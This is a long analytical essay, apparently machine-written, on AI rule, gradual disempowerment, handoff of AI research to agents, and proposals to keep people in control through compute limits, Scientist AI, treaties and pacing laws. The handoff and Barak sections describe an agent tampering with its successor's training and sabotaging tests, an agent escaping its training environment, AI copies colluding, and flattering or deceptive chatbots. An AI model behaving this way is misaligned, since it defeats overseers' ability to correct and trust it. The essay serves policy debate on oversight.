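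In the early 1960s, a hospital in Seattle had far too few kidney dialysis machines. A committee of seven, most of them not doctors, considered patients' income, education and occupation when choosing who would live. It became known as the God Committee. Many Americans were appalled when journalists described how it worked, and in 1972 Congress voted to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it.

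The story helps the case for AI, since an unprejudiced machine might have chosen better. But an AI ruler with the values of 1962 might still be considering patients' wealth today. Lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change, would make the founders' moral mistakes permanent along with their achievements.

A ruler with locked-in values could be morally better than people for a long time but eventually fall behind them. Suppose people now hold 20 seriously mistaken moral beliefs, and each generation corrects a quarter of those it inherits. An AI ruler starts with only five but never changes. After four generations people would still have about six, so they would be better off under the AI for about a century. After five generations they would have fewer than five, and from then on the AI would hold them back. These numbers are invented, and people can also become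 morally worse. But the example shows why being morally better than people when it takes power is not enough to justify an AI's permanent rule.

Defenders can reply that some lock-in is desirable. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon its protection of human dignity, and few people regret this. But it also allows the German people to adopt a new constitution, so they could still replace even the permanent clauses.

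An AI that kept revising its values, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes, would avoid making its founders' errors permanent. But it might still prevent civil disobedience, which is one way people have improved their morals. Samuel recalls Rosa Parks, who illegally refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in 1955 and helped inspire the civil rights movement. A ruler that could prevent every crime could have prevented her refusal. To allow such protests, it would have to know in advance which lawbreakers were right, or deliberately leave people room to disobey.

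### Courts, experts and central banks

Democracies already give a lot of power to people whom voters can't dismiss directly. Judges overrule elected governments, medical experts decide which drugs people may buy, and central bankers set interest rates that can put thousands of people out of work. If these arrangements are acceptable, an AI's decisions aren't objectionable just because nobody elected it.

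The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why such power need not be domination. The US Congress lets the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, use its own judgement, but only for known purposes and by permitted means. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her that night, but his power comes from her instructions, and she can end the arrangement by giving a day's notice.

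An AI ruler would be like Bob if he could keep the key forever. The table compares the two kinds of authority.

| Objection | Courts, experts and central banks | A ruler nobody can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Weak if known rules bind them and others can change those rules | Applies in full on the democratic view |
| Legitimacy | Partly answered, because elected politicians or a constitution gave them their powers | Even a fair vote can't bind later generations by their own consent |
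| Plural values | Applies, since judges and bankers also choose between goods | Applies, and nobody can choose differently later |
| Meaning and responsibility | Applies a little, though people still make the decisions and answer for them | Depends on how much the AI leaves to people |
| Lock-in | Correction is possible but may be slow | Correction is impossible unless the AI agrees |

Correction can be very slow. The US Supreme Court struck down the federal income tax in 1895, and a constitutional amendment didn't reverse the effect of that ruling until 1913. An AI that could resist removal for 18 years would be worrying, but people could still outlast it.

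The liver AI that parliament can replace belongs in the middle column if doctors supervise it and the public helps choose the weights. It would then raise few objections that did not also apply to the old committee, and a country that rejected it would lose 2,000 years of life each year. Patients would gain the same 2,000 years under an AI ruler, so they would have no medical reason to make its power permanent.

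## Could people stay in charge alongside superintelligence?

People could probably stay in charge of AI that is somewhat more capable than they are, but nobody has a convincing plan for staying in charge of a full superintelligence. The most promising proposals would keep AI below that level, at least for a time. All of them would be hard to maintain while rivals could gain by ignoring them.

A plan to keep people in charge has to stop AI from disobeying them, and also stop obedient AI from taking over so much of the world's work that nobody needs to listen to people any more. Most proposals deal much better with the first problem than the second.

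### Losing control without a takeover

People could gradually lose control of society even if no AI ever sought power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests only because they depended on people taking part.

People have some power even when their legal rights fail, because firms and states need them. Firms need workers, who can strike, and customers, who can shop elsewhere. States need officials, soldiers and taxpayers. In rich countries, about four fifths of tax revenue comes from people's earnings and spending, and only about a tenth from company profits. In August 1991, hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse the Soviet reforms. Special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, which obedient drones would have done, and the coup collapsed within three days.

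AI could remove these needs one at a time. A firm replaces its staff because machines are cheaper. The state then lives on taxes from AI profits, so it depends on a few firms more than on millions of citizens. Those firms use their wealth to win laws and public support for replacing more people, which makes them richer still. AI also helps the state shape what people read and believe, so they find it harder to organise against the change. The end point is a state that can ignore its voters, which Dean Ball warned about.

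Oil states offer a rough test of the argument. Saudi Arabia gets most of its revenue from oil and holds no national elections. Norway also earns a lot from oil but is one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969. Good institutions can evidently survive for decades after a state stops depending as heavily on taxpayers, so the "only" in the argument is too strong. But Norway still needs people to run its hospitals and defend its borders, while a fully automated state would not.

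*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might interrupt that advance by bringing to power a government that restricted the machines, or by leaving firms with too few customers. But people would have to interrupt it early, while they still had the power.

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They also argue that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the AIs in their account already do that.

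### How a board ends up only signing

Suppose a supermarket chain has 300 shops and a board of nine directors. In the first year, an AI suggests how much bread and milk each shop should order, and the managers approve every order. The suggestions are nearly always right, so the managers soon stop reading them closely. In the second year, the AI places the orders itself, because waiting for approval leaves shelves empty.

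In the third year, the AI starts negotiating with suppliers. They use AI too, so a contract that once took three weeks now takes four minutes, and no person can follow the discussion. The chain buys a second AI to check the first. A year later, AI also decides whom to hire and which shops to close. Managers can overrule it until the company finds in a study that three quarters of their interventions made things worse.

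By the fifth year, AI writes the company's strategy. The directors reject its plan once, and then profits fall, shareholders complain, and a rival whose directors approve everything gains customers. After that, the directors approve the AI's plans. They still have the legal right to refuse, but the people who could have written a different plan have left the company. If the AI makes two million decisions a month and the directors examine 100, they see one in 20,000.

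Every step was reasonable, and the AI obeyed throughout. Giving the directors more time wouldn't fully solve the problem either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of present AI agents hinders oversight, and that using them for long periods wears down the skills oversight requires. Developers tell users to review and double-check an agent's work but give them almost no way to do this well.

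They want developers to design agents that support their overseers' judgement, and employers to adopt routines that maintain their staff's skills. For example, managers in the supermarket chain could write their own order for one shop each week before seeing the AI's version. This would cost a little money, which a competitor could save by not doing it.

### Handoff inside the AI companies

AI companies are delegating their own work in a similar way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, call this "handoff" in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Handoff is narrower than handover because it concerns control over AI research and development rather than over society. But whoever controls that research shapes every later system, including any that might govern society.

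People have gone furthest in handing AI the job of carrying out the work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

AI also does most of the reviewing. Each week, monitoring systems at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. People therefore read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Reading the most suspicious cases is sensible if the monitors are good, but people will probably never see what the monitors miss.

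People still set the overall direction and approve major steps such as releasing a model. However, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent that helps train its successor could tamper with the training so that the successor shares its aims, then sabotage the tests that would reveal this. The successor would be more capable and could do the same to the next model. Companies might not notice, because standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

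The gain in speed makes it tempting to remove the last people from the process. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of its session time waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session with 80 minutes of waiting, halving the wait shortens the session to 60 minutes, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the other 40 minutes of waiting shortens it to 20, which triples the speed again. Each step towards full automation therefore brings a bigger gain than the one before, and a company that keeps people involved falls further behind in speed as its rivals automate.

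According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier developers expect to finish handing off their research to AI agents in 2027 or 2028, with the agents building their successors without human direction or approval. The current situation is less extreme than parts of their report suggest. They describe the companies as close to handing off all the work, partly because more than 90% of Anthropic's research reaches the level called "AI collaborates". At that level, AI does large pieces of work under close human direction, and people still make the decisions. The companies also choose which figures to measure and publish, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want governments to set a common reporting standard.

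### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that nobody should build a system that combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (coping with many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well), all at or above the highest human level. He thinks this combination makes people so effective and would let machines replace them completely.

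Systems that lack at least one of the properties would remain available as "tool AI". AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman but narrow. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A chatbot may be general and brilliant but wait for approval at every step. A hospital could use superhuman tools for diagnosis and drug design while its doctors decided how to combine them. Relying on such tools would also slow gradual disempowerment, because firms would still need people to use them.

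Autonomy is easy to add, however. A short program can turn a chatbot into a simple agent by feeding each answer back to it with an instruction to continue. Companies have moved quickly toward greater autonomy since Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, and Anthropic's thousands of agents already combine a good deal of autonomy with broad ability.

He therefore wants hard limits on computing power as well, for both training AI and running it. Limiting the power used to run a system would keep it from working too fast for people to supervise. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks they could build the limits into the hardware, as phone makers do with security features.

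Better software would weaken these limits over time. Suppose building a superintelligence today would take 1,000 times the permitted computing power, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. After a little over six years, the limit would no longer prevent superintelligence. Regulators could lower the limit, but they might then have to ban systems that hospitals and businesses already used.

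Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, doubts that very capable AI can remain a "mere tool". He expects many current patterns in AI behaviour to reverse, perhaps suddenly, once AI is capable enough. If so, tool AI is safe only below some unknown level of intelligence. Aguirre does not rule out building more independent systems one day, provided people first learn to do it safely and humanity as a whole chooses to.

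### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants AI that is intelligent but has no agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea.

The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available evidence and gives each a probability. The other uses the theories to answer questions. Suppose bees are dying, and the system gives a 70% probability that a pesticide is the cause and 30% that a parasite is. A ban on the pesticide would have an 80% chance of saving the bees if the pesticide is the cause and 10% if the parasite is. The system would then put the chance that a ban saves the bees at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%, and would have no preference about whether they survive.

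Developers train ordinary chatbots partly to give answers that people like, which can teach them to flatter or deceive. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimate how likely the sentence is to be true. For each question, it would aim for the single correct probability given the evidence, so it should have no incentive to distort its answers. This design is the best available reply to Yudkowsky's argument that a question-answering machine needs goals of its own, though nobody has yet shown that training can produce a system without them.

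Bengio also suggests using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause harm, and a simple rule would block actions whose risk was too high. The estimates would have to be extremely accurate. If a company's agents take ten million actions a day and the guardrail allows anything with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, as many as ten such harms could still happen each day on average.

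A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would be most likely to achieve some aim and then carrying it out. Companies that want an AI to finish their work would have a reason to do this. If governments and firms followed its advice on everything because it was nearly always right, the people in charge would end up in the same position as the supermarket's directors.

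### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could use superintelligent abilities without building a single superintelligent agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task with a fixed budget and deadline, then stop.

If a city wanted a bridge, one service would draft designs, another would test whether they could bear the load, and a third would estimate the cost. The city council would then choose a design. AI research could work the same way, with separate services proposing new methods, running experiments and checking results. AI could then improve quickly without any system improving itself. Unlike Aguirre's tools, the services together could do everything an AGI could do.

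The checks work well only if the services fail independently. If three independent checkers each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But if they are copies of one model, they may all miss the same flaws, and the rate could be as high as one in ten. Copies might also cooperate against the people they serve.

Drexler was partly right, since companies do run large numbers of AI agents on separate tasks. But most of these agents come from a few general models, because a single model trained on almost everything has proved very useful. Customers also tend to want a whole job done. If one firm sells an AI bridge designer that needs forty approvals and another sells one that needs none, the second will often be cheaper and faster. Even if every service stayed within its limits, a complete set of them could do everyone's job.

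### A personal AI for everyone

Another way to prevent an AI ruler is to spread AI so widely that no system or owner can dominate. Meta and Microsoft already say they want to give people AI of their own. Parekh, who writes about the technology industry, expects "billions of AIs" working for eight billion people, and lists five possibilities for who should decide about AI: one AI, a few labs, one national capital, two capitals, or billions.

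In principle, a tenant's AI could argue with a landlord's AI, and a citizen's AI could find mistakes in a government's budget. Nobody could easily seize power, because everybody else would have a capable AI on their side. Of the proposals, this one would benefit ordinary people most directly.

But eight billion assistants wouldn't be independent of one another if they ran on three companies' models, because a company that changed its model overnight could influence billions of people at once. Owners would also have unequal power, since a bank could pay for 10,000 times as much computing power as a tenant. If people could instead download powerful models and change them freely, companies would have less control over how the models were used, but no one else could control this either. If only one person in a billion wanted to release a deadly virus, eight people with access to powerful models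 would want to do so.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explains in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) why people disagree about sharing AI. Those who expect AI to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did want all of humanity to have it, so that a small group in one country can't decide who gets second-class access. Those who think a world-destroying system may be less than three years away are more likely to ask why anyone is building it. Giving everyone a personal AI could therefore be a good policy with today's models but a terrible one with superintelligence.

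Personal AI might even speed up gradual disempowerment. Someone who lets an AI negotiate, invest and vote in company meetings without asking first will often do better than someone who insists on understanding each decision, so people may give up control of AIs they still own.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The reasoning for such a limit applies even if alignment succeeds. Altman and Brockman wrote, in a passage that Faisal quotes, that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". For example, a good chess player can usually follow a grandmaster's explanation of a move, but may learn nothing from a computer's explanation if it consists of ten million variations.

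*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles they suggested. One is that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The other is that a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold of ability. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

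Constantin reports that OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is a score for how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

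Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, provided that everyone tests their models on the same text and nobody trains on it. But it is a poor way to compare AI with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse than even small models of the time. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, when it couldn't run a shop. The score also leaves out what a model learns in later training, as Kaplan has noted, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable agent.

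OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, concluded that OpenAI's proposal was a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a rule that makes progress conditional on safeguards could become a real limit. But companies can't break a limit until it has a number, and OpenAI's post also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

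In September, OpenAI temporarily halted work on its strongest models because an agent had escaped from its closed training environment. The halt, which the company says came "at a real competitive cost", is some evidence that it is willing to lose ground to rivals for the sake of caution. OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind.

Such rules would need inspectors, and OpenAI is trying out a small version of inspection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six of the group's staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, and assess whether anyone would detect it. OpenAI agreed that they could publicly describe any limits on their work. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI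 Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. If a company can restrict inspectors it has invited, it could probably hide a good deal from inspectors sent by a rival.

### Barak's condition and Mowshowitz's reply

Boaz Barak expects people to lose control on the present course, but he thinks they could keep it by using AI to monitor other AI. As Mowshowitz describes the plan, aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world.

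An invented example shows why speed matters. Suppose the most capable misaligned AI has a tenth of the ability it would need to defeat society's defences. Its ability doubles every four months, while the defences double in strength every year. Its ability relative to the defences then grows fourfold each year, and it overtakes them in about 20 months. If its ability doubled only once a year, it would never catch up.

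Barak's plan therefore needs a limit on the rate of progress, but by this account he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. It also depends on people knowing which systems are aligned. If the monitors had the same faults as the systems they monitored, adding more monitors would not help.

Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its kind but thinks it confirms that "The Plan is No Plan". In his view, Barak hopes to improve existing safety methods gradually, on a better path than the current one, without knowing how to get onto that path. Mowshowitz sees not building superintelligence as the only good alternative to handover, because the other plans he knows of are worse or too unstable to last.

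The supermarket chain shows what he means by unstable. Its directors could have kept rejecting the AI's plans, but they would have kept losing customers to the rival. A company that kept its researchers in the loop, or a country that kept its generals in the loop, would face the same pressure. The pressure would be much weaker if everyone had to follow the same rule, so his claim is strongest against plans that each company can adopt or abandon on its own.

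Mowshowitz's claim covers only the plans he knows, and he says it would be "really good" for someone to find a better one. But the proposals described here do little to refute him, because they keep people in charge largely by postponing the kind of system he doesn't think people could control. Aguirre would not allow anyone to build a full superintelligence for now, OpenAI would allow superintelligence only up to some limit, and Barak's plan depends on the whole industry slowing down.

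### How the proposals compare

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has tried any of these plans on a large scale.

| Proposal | Benefits kept | Resistance to competition | Can outsiders check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the three properties apart | Many, including better medicine, but less automation | Weak, unless limits on computing power bind everyone | Fairly well for computing power, poorly for autonomy |
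| Scientist AI | Most scientific benefits | Weak, because agents finish the job | Poorly, since it takes access to the training and to how customers use the system |
| Many services | Nearly all | Weak, because joining the services together saves time | Poorly, since inspectors must see how the parts connect |
| Personal AI for everyone | Nearly all, and widely shared | Strong, because companies want to sell it | Easily for who has access, poorly for who really controls it |
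| Limits relative to people | Most at first, depending on the limit | Weak until rivals agree | Partly, if companies let inspectors test their models |
| AI monitoring with slower progress | Nearly all, but later | Weak until rivals slow down too | Poorly, unless inspectors can work inside companies |

Personal AI holds up best under competition because it restrains companies least, so it also offers little protection against a superintelligence. Limits on computing power are the easiest to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors could count chips without understanding how a model works. A promise to keep AI non-agentic is much harder to check, because someone could break it with a few lines of code on a private computer.

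Some of the proposals would work better together. A limit on computing power could give Bengio time to develop a reliable guardrail, and the guardrail could judge narrow services more easily than an agent free to act as it chooses. A combination might deal fairly well with disobedient AI. It would do less about gradual disempowerment, because firms and states would still have little reason to keep relying on people who cost more and work more slowly. Tools that can't act alone would do the most to keep people needed, but only because people would still have to do some of the work.

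## How could society prevent or delay it, and who should decide?

Governments could probably delay superintelligence for years by limiting the computing power used to train AI, if the United States and China agreed to the limits and could verify each other's compliance. No such agreement exists, and for now a handful of companies decide how fast to develop AI. Elected governments have a better claim to make that decision, although they are accountable to only part of the world's population.

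### Whether the public has agreed

Émile P. Torres, a critic who co-coined the term TESCREAL, thinks the companies are making a decision that isn't theirs to make. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses them of "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people" while claiming to respect democracy. A writer for the news site Common Dreams makes a similar charge and asks whom AI should be aligned with, since a system that obeyed a dictator perfectly could be terrible for everyone else.

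Defenders of the companies can point out that millions of people choose to pay for AI, and that elected governments could have stopped its development but haven't. President Trump, who won an election, has opposed a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. New technologies don't usually need public permission either, and the telephone was introduced without a referendum.

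This is weak consent. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with emails hasn't agreed to share the risk from its successors, and a neighbour who has never used AI bears the same risk. Voters choose a president on many issues at once. About 96% of the world's people can't vote in American elections, and Chinese citizens can't vote out their own government. Still, voters can replace a legislature that ignores them, a power they don't have over a company's board.

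A halt also needs less agreement than a launch does, because a parliament that regrets stopping development can allow it again, though too late for patients who died waiting for a cure. If a company launches a superintelligence that takes control, people can't vote to undo the launch.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in AI development in case one became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

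### What the polls found

At the end of September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered US voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as a system that surpasses human intelligence in almost every area, "including scientific research, strategy, and persuasion". It found that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The sampling error in this poll is about three points either way, so the majority against building it is probably not due to chance. But the definition mentions persuasion, which sounds sinister, and doesn't mention cures for disease, so different wording might have produced a smaller majority.

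People are less keen to stop AI altogether. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, gave four options for what US companies should do. Of those who answered, 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These answers are compatible with the 58%, because someone can want better medical AI and still oppose ever building a superintelligence.

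The AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, interviewed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% thought so and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The poll also found that 39% trusted neither major party to do a good job with AI.

AP-NORC also came closest to asking about handover. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar support in both parties. That suggests a handover would be very unpopular. But the question did not describe the case handoverists have in mind, an AI that had proved better than people at governing. A fair test would describe such an AI, then ask separately about giving it power that voters could take back and power that they couldn't.

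All of these polls took place in the United States in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when warnings about extinction were widely covered in the news, so some of the worry they measured may fade.

### A ban until two conditions are met

The strictest proposal with wide support is a short statement from October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

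At present, anyone may build a superintelligence unless a law forbids it. Under the statement, nobody could build one until both conditions were met. The second condition, public support, is important for anyone who objects even to a benevolent AI ruler, because the public could refuse such a ruler even if scientists agreed it would be perfectly safe.

The signatories didn't say how many scientists make a consensus, or whether "public" means the citizens of one country or of every country. If every country had to agree, one government could block superintelligence forever. If a majority of the world's people were enough, India and China would have more than a third of the votes. A ban also needs a definition of superintelligence that inspectors can apply before one exists, because it may be too late afterwards.

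### A treaty that counts chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has tried to supply that definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that limits how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, anyone may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
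|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed |

Scher and colleagues set a cautiously low upper limit on training computation because nobody knows how much would make a model dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

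They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the upper limit and two weeks to reach the lower one.

Governments would have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, electricity use, spies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then visit data centres to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

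Counting chips would not be enough, because better methods would weaken both these limits and Aguirre's every year. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview many of them.

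Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, countries could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project, which seems to allow sabotage or even air strikes. The restrictions could last for decades. Before lifting them, governments might require researchers to show several years of success in solving alignment problems.

The draft treaty is already somewhat out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before AI could do much of the work of AI research. They write that after that point, governments would also need to control how people run existing models, which would require more intrusive checks. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need those checks.

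### A slower route to 2040

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 but doesn't think people can prevent it forever. Axios' *First look* describes the plan, *AI 2040*, as a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep improving their systems, but over perhaps a decade instead of a year. They would publish everything except the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) so outsiders could check their work.

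This plan gives up fewer benefits than the treaty and restricts companies less, since they could continue to grow. But it requires finer judgement from inspectors, who would have to decide whether a company was advancing slowly enough instead of only detecting whether it was advancing, as they would under a ban.

The plan would delay an AI ruler rather than prevent one, because it eventually leads to a handover. People who worry mainly about unsafe AI may find that acceptable. The plan would also give those who object to any ruler that people can't remove 14 years to persuade everyone else.

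Its six authors admit that governments may not listen. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of them, told Axios it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good".

### Amodei's pacing

Amodei thinks companies should slow down but not stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law with five parts, which Lotz (2026) lists in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*:

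- Companies would have to assess the risks of new models.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of employees.
- A speed limit would prevent fully automatic recursive self-improvement.
- Companies would have to pace the frontier, which means holding back more capable models until safety has caught up.

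The speed limit is the most original part. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

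The delay may be substantial commercially, but in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's researchers are still working, so the delayed model can include whatever they discover in the meantime, and later models may hardly be delayed at all.

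Lifland expects waiting periods to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

These figures come from a computer model of a process that has never happened, and Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay. The figures also leave out how Anthropic uses the time. If better security prevents someone from stealing the AI, the delay will have been worthwhile even if the date hardly changes.

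Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and mentions international agreements only sparingly. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years. Because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, slowing down for that long would require China's cooperation. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. METR doubts Anthropic's safety evidence even for existing models, which suggests that Lifland is closer to the truth.

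Others doubt that voluntary steps are enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports most of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in a race to copy them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people are also voluntary, because no outside body enforces them.

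### The law in December 2026

No US federal law limits how capable an AI system may be. Members of Congress have made three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Approval before release | Who tests the models | Limits on the speed of progress |
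|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No, and no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, through a licence | Independent organisations | Not directly |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Models must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which in effect would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It is also the only one with Republican support, though from a single backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, it will have grown 32-fold by then.

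None of the three would forbid superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would, but in September members of both parties expected no AI bill to move soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner. The White House has acted faster on a smaller matter, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

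Campaigners have also tried the courts. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. A victory could stop these companies from developing such models without Congress acting. But it would not bind developers abroad, and a judge applying consumer law would be making a decision that should belong to a legislature.

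China has announced AI legislation but not yet passed it. On 3 November, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up work on AI laws and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), published by the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay doesn't commit China to a treaty, but it is some evidence against the common American assumption that Chinese leaders would never take the danger seriously.

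### Objections to a ban

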